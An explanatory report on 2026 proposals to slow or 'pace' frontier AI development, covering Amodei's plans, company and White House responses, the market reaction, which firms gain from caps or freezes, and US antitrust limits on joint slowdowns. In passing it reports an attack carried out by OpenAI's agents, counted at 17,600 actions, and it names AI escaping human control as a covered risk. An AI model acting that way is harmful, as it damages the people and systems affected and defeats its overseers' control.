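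Amodei said he did not want to halt training or technical progress. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast", but that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also said that under coordinated pacing, developers would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead. This is a large part of why the proposal appeals to the leading companies and why others are suspicious of it.

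Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's plan gives governments a role, but the only step under way at the time was one Anthropic had designed for itself.

### The ladder of international agreements

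Amodei's third step includes several levels of agreement that world leaders might reach, ordered from easiest to hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the easier ones.

The easiest measure to agree on would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons or letting users do so. Governments could agree to this without slowing AI development. The United States and its adversaries would find it harder to agree to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. Testing would delay some releases, but developers could keep improving their models meanwhile.

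A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might gain a lot of safety. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. Inspectors could count missiles, but it is much less obvious how anyone would measure how fast a rival's AI was improving itself.

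Amodei treats a full pause as the most difficult agreement to reach, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believed safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### What Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind endorsed

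Altman had been moving in the same direction since the summer. The day after the employees' letter came out, he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After Amodei's essay, he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. ABC News reported that he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards for advanced AI but said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting.

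For Altman, pacing means putting more of the company's effort into safety while its models continue to improve. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected this to have a downside, which he thought worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing "increasingly capable" AI responsibly. The coordinated pause he had discussed with his staff a few days earlier would have gone further, and he expected it to require his rivals' participation. A company can pace its work this way without its rivals and decide for itself how much that requires.

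Musk also said that AI development needed to slow down, and responded favourably to Amodei's essay. He had supported a pause in 2023 too, before building one of the companies that would have had to join it. His support could therefore have more effect in 2026 than in 2023 if he acted on it, because he now had a frontier developer of his own to slow.

Some Google DeepMind employees supported the general idea of pacing in July. Besides Sekhon, the signatories at Google included Anca Dragan, its vice president for AI safety and alignment, and the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda. Their signatures did not commit the company, and Mowshowitz's account of corporate endorsements the next day mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google later signed a White House safety accord as a company, but that accord addressed oversight rather than speed.

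It proved easier to agree on a general direction than on a plan. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how difficult pacing is, even before it tried to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### The answer from the White House

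President Trump pushed back. He and David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised him on AI, said the companies were free to slow down on their own.

They were right that no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to go as fast as possible, and Altman had made a similar point about not waiting for legislation. But Amodei and the signatories of the employees' letter were asking for help because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Permission to slow down doesn't solve that problem, and it leaves the companies responsible for managing their own speed, which they could already do.

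On September 29, Trump and six companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia attended the meeting, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

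Amodei liked the accord's recommendation of steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had set up with China that month. The administration had therefore accepted some measures that could support a slowdown, but had declined to ask for one.

### What had changed by December

The companies had carried out some of their promises, Anthropic most visibly. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, and in October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that METR had already found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR had therefore confirmed part of Amodei's reason for pacing.

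Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The delay in pretraining its next model gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January.

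The most specific commitment appeared on November 30 in a second essay. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. It calls this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit. The Straits Times noted that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, and that companies have to weigh safety against investors' wish for new models.

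The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considered the promise hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

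His argument assumes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, about the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Even these totals overstate the delay, because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model during each wait. But Amodei has said the waiting period may grow, and a company that has tried a short wait will know more about the drawbacks of a longer one.

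OpenAI's record is more mixed. In early August it said it would slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model 27 days later, and outsiders can't tell how much sooner it would otherwise have come out. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework while its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold. In September it put off going public that year while it continued its safety work.

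Anthropic slowed its releases, and OpenAI held back some of its development for a time. Each company decided only about its own models. No agreement limited how fast the frontier developers could move as a group, and nobody outside them had the authority to slow them all down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law he now wants Congress to pass. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. States could mostly go further. He also said that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm caused by its carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed. Mowshowitz was less happy with Anthropic's "race to the top", which he argued also encourages others to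 race towards superintelligence.

### The proposals compared

The table leaves out the White House accord, which would not slow development.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | What starts and ends it | Who must join | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately, for at least six months | All AI laboratories | Voluntary and verifiable, with a government moratorium if laboratories failed to act |
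| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Everyone | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty (November 2025) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | On agreement, until development can continue without catastrophic risk | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, monitored facilities and legal bans on research |
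| Sanders's data center bill (March 2026) | Construction of new data centers | On passage, until Congress enacts safeguards | Anyone building in the United States | US law |
| "When AI Builds Itself" (June 2026) | Frontier development, if the option is used | Not specified | Developers at or near the frontier | Verification that others are also slowing, by means still to be developed |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to pace automated AI development | If a slowdown becomes necessary | An international effort with US support | Tools still to be developed |
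| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI temporarily | On passage; the pause ends when a regulator has rules and reviews in place | Developers under US law, with other countries to follow by agreement | A federal agency, corporate death penalty and up to 20 years in prison |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) | The rate of capability progress, without halting training | Now, with no fixed end | Frontier companies in democracies, then other governments | Embedded evaluators, industry standards and government agreements |
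| Anthropic's waiting period (November 2026) | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | After each such model is trained, for 14 days | Anthropic alone | Voluntary |

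## Which firms gain and which lose when development is slowed?

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether he is right depends on what the pacing rule limits and which firms it covers. Some rules would keep trailing firms in their current positions, while others would let them catch up within a year.

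### Three firms and four rules

Suppose Firm A leads Firm B by 6 months and Firm C by 18, and each firm normally gains one month of progress every month. If C starts at 0, then B starts at 12 and A at 18. The table shows where they would stand after 12 months. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | A | B | C | B trails A by | C trails A by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 24 | 12 | 6 months | 18 months |
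| Every firm frozen at its present level | 18 | 12 | 0 | 6 months | 18 months |
| No firm may go beyond A's present level | 18 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 6 months |
| A alone slows to half speed | 24 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 12 months |

A freeze leaves the gaps between the firms unchanged. A cap at firm A's level stops only A at first. B reaches the cap after six months and has to stop too, while C keeps gaining for the whole year. Slowing A alone also lets B catch up, but C gains less than it would under the cap.

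The followers would disagree with each other as well as with A. B would rather slow A alone, since that leaves B's 12-month lead over C intact, while C would prefer the cap because it cuts that lead to 6 months.

A speed limit for everyone is closer to what Amodei has in mind. If all three firms went at half speed, B would still trail A by 6 months' worth of progress and C would trail by 18. But B would need 12 months instead of 6 to reach A's present level, so A could sell a better model than B's for twice as long before B matched it. Amodei's claim about commercial advantage holds up well under this kind of rule, and B and C have reason to dislike it.

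The table also assumes that the gaps would have stayed the same in an open race, but they might widen if AI speeds up AI research and the leader has the best AI. If A alone doubled its pace, roughly the effect METR found at Anthropic, it would reach 42 after a year, with B trailing by 18 months and C by 30. Compared with that race, a freeze would leave A in front but with much less influence. Halving A's doubled speed would just keep the gaps at 6 and 18 months.

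The 2023 open letter, known as a call for a pause, was in effect a six-month cap at the level of GPT-4. OpenAI's rivals could have used that time to catch up, which would have suited a newcomer such as Musk's xAI. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small example of the leader slowing down alone.

These calculations leave out what happens after the rule ends. Under a cap, A could keep buying chips, hiring and collecting ideas, and might quickly pull ahead again once it ended. If it didn't, the firms would resume the race level with one another, which is the most dangerous case in the race model.

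### Living off the models already on sale

A leading firm that stops improving its models can still sell them and no longer has to pay to train the next ones. Figures Anthropic published in October show how much this might save. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion of that on serving customers and $9.7 billion, nearly 60% of revenue, on computing and infrastructure for developing future models.

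If Anthropic could stop all that development and keep its customers, it would save more than $19 billion a year at the same rate of spending. It could also use some of the freed computing power to serve more customers. Computing power has been scarce enough in the industry that OpenAI had to turn away new subscribers to its $200 plan.

In practice Anthropic could not save nearly that much. Kahn reports that it has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips, and that it must pay much of this even if it uses little computing power. Anthropic made those commitments expecting to grow. It told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash to meet them.

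Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of its revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. These customers seem to respond when competitors offer better models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, still very high by ordinary standards, and connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. It also mentions seasonal effects, so the cause isn't certain.

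A freeze would protect this income because no rival could release a better model. A cap would endanger it because, once B and C sold models as good as A's, customers could use competing offers to bargain for lower prices. Anthropic warned investors that it might have to lower its prices. A leader with large fixed commitments is therefore at greater risk from a cap than a leader without them.

### The cost of following the rules

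Some safety costs are about the same whatever the size of the firm. If hosting evaluators, filing reports and securing a building cost $50 million every six months, that would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. The start-up would have to raise prices, find more investors or stay out of the market.

Other costs grow with the amount of computing a developer does. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a small developer would pay far less for it than OpenAI would. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much of the cost of frontier safety is fixed, so it's hard to say how much the proposed standards would burden small firms. That also depends on whether the rules apply to them at all.

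### Chips, data centres and the market on September 14

Chip makers look like the clearest losers, since developers that train fewer models need fewer chips. Their shares fell on Monday, September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay of September 12. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, while the Nasdaq index fund fell 0.5%.

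Shares in firms further up the supply chain fell by a larger percentage than Nvidia's. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), reported falls of 7.25% for ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and 12.58% for Soitec, a French supplier of chip materials. Nvidia's smaller percentage fall erased $176.6 billion of its market value.

Shares also fell at companies that finance or equip data centres. Citing CNBC, the news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) that SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10%, and that Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric also dropped.

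The big cloud companies did better, although they spend more on AI infrastructure than almost anyone. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building and keep earning revenue from what they already had while their spending fell. He compared this to the surge in Amazon's cash flow after it cut back warehouse construction following the pandemic.

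Luria's argument applies to a company that owns finished data centres and has other businesses to fill them, but not to one that has borrowed to build for customers who may not come. Roytburg noted that "neoclouds", smaller companies that mainly rent out AI computing power, also came under pressure. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion in contracts with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so Anthropic, rather than the owner, would bear some of the loss from an unneeded data centre, as long as it could pay.

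One day's prices are weak evidence of what a slowdown would do. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government debt had reached 5%, and traders expected interest rates to rise. Nvidia's shares had already been falling. They dropped 8.32% over the five trading days to September 14, according to Yicai, and about 5 percentage points of that came before Amodei published anything. Some of that earlier fall may reflect the same debate, because Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week.

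The split between chip makers and cloud companies, with Nvidia down and Alphabet up, is more informative than the size of the fall because it is harder to attribute to oil prices and interest rates. The split fits Luria's account, but he doubted that a slowdown was under way, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Prices that day reflected a possibility that many investors probably thought remote.

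Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected no fall in spending. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up, and would need chips to do so. In the table's terms, Luria was picturing a freeze and Ives a slowdown for the leaders alone. Chip makers would fare very differently in the two cases.

### What investors made of Anthropic

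Anthropic was able to sell its shares despite having called for a slowdown. The IPO price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as a record. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price while American indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

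Investors may have concluded that pacing would protect Anthropic's position, or that it would never happen. Anthropic's prospectus gave them reason to believe the latter. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told them it would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow frontier development on its own. The company also said it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to automate AI development, which is the activity Amodei wants speed limits on.

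OpenAI may have put off its listing out of caution, which delays the money a listing would bring in. Altman said that going public in 2026 would come at an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI can still raise money privately, though, and it may have had other reasons to wait.

### Open-weight developers and firms that only use AI

A cap would help open-weight developers more than almost anyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones on average, so at their normal pace they would reach a cap set at the frontier in about four months. Customers could then download for free a model as good as those Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

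Rules about releases would hurt open-weight developers because they can't recall a model once it is released. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can release it early and withdraw it if something goes wrong, while an open-weight developer has to find every serious problem before release. If regulators demand the same confidence from both, the open-weight developer will have to test more or wait longer.

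In The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), Amodei proposed that governments require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, instead of banning American businesses from using open-weight models. He argued that a ban would do little about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Equal tests would still have unequal effects, for the reason above. The unequal effects may be justified if models that nobody can recall are more dangerous, but the burden on their developers is the same either way.

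Firms that only use AI would lose the improvements they were counting on. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that a pause would stop advances in medicine and farming and hold back young entrepreneurs. He also worries that it would let hackers catch up with the companies defending against them, since attackers can make up for weaker models with more labour and defenders therefore need to stay ahead.

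The argument that a pause on developing new models would hurt defence against hackers is stronger than the argument that it would hurt farmers and doctors. Farmers and doctors would keep the models already in use, and they have hardly exhausted what those can do. Users might even gain from a cap if it led to cheaper models. But cyber defence depends on staying ahead of attackers, so a defender who stands still loses ground as soon as an attacker improves.

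A slowdown could also help software companies whose products AI threatens to replace. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*, described billions of dollars moving from chips towards software on September 14. But Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft all build AI as well as use it, so their rise doesn't show how investors rated ordinary software firms.

### The charge that leaders want protection

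Many critics think the leading companies support a slowdown because it would protect them. They accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. Two older ideas from economics explain how this might work.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose serving a customer costs firm A $10 and its nearest rival $12. A can charge just under $12 without losing the customer, for a profit of about $2. If a safety rule adds $1 to A's costs and $3 to the rival's, A spends $11 but can charge just under $15. Its profit doubles to about $4, and the customer pays about $3 more.

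The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", also in 1983, for the alliances that get such rules passed. Baptists publicly argued for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they could sell illegally when the shops were shut. In the AI debate, critics cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading companies as the bootleggers, although a company such as Anthropic may include many people of both kinds.

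In *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican congressional leaders, argues that Sanders's plans would favor the largest companies. He says a pause would turn into a system of permits, with officials deciding what to forbid and who gets an exception. Those officials would depend on the largest companies for technical advice, and the same companies could easily absorb the cost of complying. Mittal grew up in India while it was dismantling the "License Raj", its system of industrial permits and quotas. He recalls that big businesses hired lawyers and cultivated officials, while rules meant to protect small producers kept them small.

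The AI Daily Brief reported that after the employees' letter in July, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that the two leading American laboratories wanted their government to seek constraints on the whole sector. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, lists several ways the leading companies might benefit from a slowdown. Expensive standards and limits on chip exports could block smaller and Chinese competitors, voluntary steps could delay stricter laws such as Sanders's, and the companies could turn to making profits. It also suggests that a pause would be a convenient excuse if models had stopped improving, though METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

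Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, agreed on September 14 that there were complicated motives behind the calls for a slowdown, according to Yicai. He called the choice between fast innovation and safety a false one. His own motives are also complicated, since Nvidia had just lost $176.6 billion in value and had led an industry letter defending open-weight models that July.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed and that a slowdown was impossible anyway. This view is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. A company can gain attention by asking for a slowdown it doesn't expect, but rules can protect it only if they are adopted.

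### How the companies' defenders can reply

Leaders would also give up growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and its commitments assume that it will keep growing fast, so it has a lot to lose if growth stops, even in first place. But Anthropic has asked for limits that would bind its rivals too, so it would give up growth but keep its rank. Whether that is a sacrifice depends on how fast it would have extended its lead, or been overtaken, without the limits.

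Lawmakers can also exempt small firms by applying the rules only above some threshold of computing power, capability or revenue. Mittal himself prefers guardrails for the largest frontier models to a general pause. A threshold at A's present level would exempt C for 18 months, but C would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor, probably with far less revenue than A. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would exempt C for as long as it stayed behind, but it would also exempt models as capable as the ones lawmakers had worried about 18 months earlier.

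A company can profit from a warning that is true. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and has nothing obvious to gain from stricter rules on them, published its own account of the attack by OpenAI's agents and counted 17,600 actions. That evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Amodei. His motives don't show that his preferred remedy is right, so it is reasonable to accept the warning and still want somebody else to write the thresholds.

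Anthropic's prospectus is limited evidence of the company's sincerity about AI risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk when they sell shares, so they would include this one whether or not it worried them. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger considerably in the prospectus compared with what it says elsewhere.

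### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Economists have measured whether a demanding rule, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), helped the largest firms in another part of the technology industry. The EU began enforcing the GDPR on May 25, 2018. It restricted how companies of all sizes could collect and use personal data.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR. These suppliers do jobs such as placing advertisements and counting visitors. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of them for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%.

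Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Ten equal firms would score 0.10, and a 17% rise would bring that to 0.117. Most of the measured increase came from suppliers that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook increased their relative shares. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the changes in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely, persisted.

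This supports part of the charge. A rule that applied to everyone favoured the two biggest firms, at least for a while, and it could do so without either of them having asked for it. Much of this effect came from websites, the suppliers' customers, choosing which suppliers to keep. Businesses that have to answer for the AI they use might likewise choose a developer with well-known evaluators over one they have never heard of.

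The study compares the same market before and after the law, so other events could have contributed, although such a sharp drop in a single week points strongly to the GDPR. A bigger problem in applying the study to AI is that the GDPR did not limit how fast Google could improve its products or exempt firms below a certain size. The study is a fair guide to the common safety standards in Amodei's second step, particularly if they applied to firms of every size, but a poor guide to a cap on the most capable models, because a cap would stop the leader first.

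## May rival developers agree on safety rules among themselves, and who would be left out?

Amodei wants the frontier companies to write much of a common safety standard together, but American law restricts agreements between competitors. The legal risk depends on what they agree about. They can probably warn one another about an attack without much risk, but a joint limit on how fast they develop AI could expose them to years of lawsuits.

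### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw many ordinary business deals, so courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. Price-fixing is the best-known example. An agreement to limit output is another, because reducing supply tends to raise prices.

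Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court might treat a pause as a limit on output because competitors would be promising one another to stop developing and releasing products. A company that slows down alone runs no such risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements. It may also slow down after seeing a rival do so, as long as the two haven't arranged it. A joint pause would need written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating to be credible, and a plaintiff could use all of these to prove an agreement existed.

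The developers would reply that they had agreed for the sake of safety. The Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges applying the rule of reason can ask how an agreement affects competition, but they can't accept the argument that competition itself is the problem, and the case for pacing AI rests largely on that argument.

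Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any sale. Badly built bridges also posed catastrophic risks to such people, though on a different scale. Courts sometimes weigh an output limit instead of condemning it outright. The Supreme Court did so in a 1984 case about televised college football, because teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which had set the limit, still lost. AI developers would have more trouble with that argument, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' consent.

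No frontier developers have made such an agreement, so no court has ruled on one. Besides the likely verdict, a company's lawyers have to consider who could sue and how much they could collect. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages, and customers can sue as a class. State attorneys general can sue too, even if federal officials have decided not to.

### What they could agree on, from safest to riskiest

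Sharing information about threats is the safest kind of cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* presumes existing law already permits some of it. Its main example is "distillation", in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. US companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale through deceptive accounts. The US companies could compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use to catch them, and none of this information would help the companies fix prices.

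Shared tests carry somewhat more risk. Rivals in many industries agree on how to test products while remaining free to make what they like. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, told the US competition agencies that coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition. This argument avoids the problem raised by the 1978 ruling, because a test that helps buyers recognise a secure model gives developers a reason to compete on security. The risk grows if the largest companies design a test that only they can afford to take.

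An agreement on release conditions is riskier because it keeps products off the market. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

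The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. It is small if each decides for itself whether to pause in response to public pressure, but if they all sign an agreement to pause, a court might condemn it outright. Felstead considers a middle version more defensible, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Under this arrangement, however, one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

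Just Security describes a case in which release conditions would work only if companies adopted them jointly. Several American companies with similar new models might want to limit them to trusted customers at first, so that Chinese developers can't distil them. If one company released its model more freely, Chinese developers could distil that one instead. The same problem arises if companies want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but each fears that the others will use the extra time to get ahead.

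Speed limits are the riskiest rules because they hold back models that nobody has found anything wrong with, whereas a release condition applies only to a model that has failed a test. Amodei's second step includes such limits, which is why he wants the government's help with it.

### The lawful routes

| Route | Who supervises it | What companies gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance review | The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement of whether the agency expects to sue | Often takes months, and private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
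| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The same two agencies, which receive notice of the project | The rule of reason, and ordinary instead of triple damages | Suits formal research ventures and standards bodies, not a pause |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A federal official, with the Attorney General and the FTC | A defence against antitrust claims | Needs the administration to sponsor it on national defence grounds |
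| New exemption | Whoever Congress chooses | Whatever protection Congress grants | Congress has to pass it |

Advance review is the simplest route for a single, well-defined project. The Justice Department issues business review letters, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. Both suit a plan that can wait, such as a shared testing laboratory. They are less useful to researchers who have just found a flaw in several companies' models and need to discuss it the same day.

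The joint research statute is also a poor fit for urgent work. As Just Security points out, companies generally need a formal arrangement before they can notify the agencies, and researchers exchanging warnings seldom have one. The law could cover a venture to develop better safety tests, but a promise to stop doing research is hard to describe as joint research.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 as the United States mobilised for the Korean War, allows the government to bring competitors together to make an agreement if it finds conditions that may threaten national defence. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. A federal official chairs the drafting meetings, which are fully transcribed and normally open to outsiders unless the subject is secret. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency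 used the Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

This route provides more public oversight than any other in the table, but it requires an administration that wants the agreement. An agreement to share warnings about Chinese distillation might appeal to the Trump administration, which has promised to help companies coordinate against such distillation. A limit on the pace of AI development would be much harder to present as a contribution to national defence while the President's policy is to press ahead.

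Some lawyers think the companies should make better use of the existing routes to cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The agencies could also reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since asked the public what should replace them. In an earlier piece for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the agencies could use new guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

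Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, partly because the announcement didn't bind private plaintiffs, and in December 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption. Its main effect was to let company lawyers approve the sharing. As Just Security concedes, the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal.

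### The argument over an exemption

On July 13, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to do the same for AI by filing an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate set the amendment aside for possible later action (Congressional Record, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

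On July 23 Schiff and Banks also introduced a separate bill with Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies when they exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks, and when they agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. The July 13 amendment had protected only the exchange of information to plan such a delay, not the agreement itself.

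The risks covered by the bill include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft by China and other named countries, and AI that escapes human control. Self-improving AI counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the others. The bill could therefore cover the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed in September, although the senators had promoted the bill mostly as a defence against Chinese distillation.

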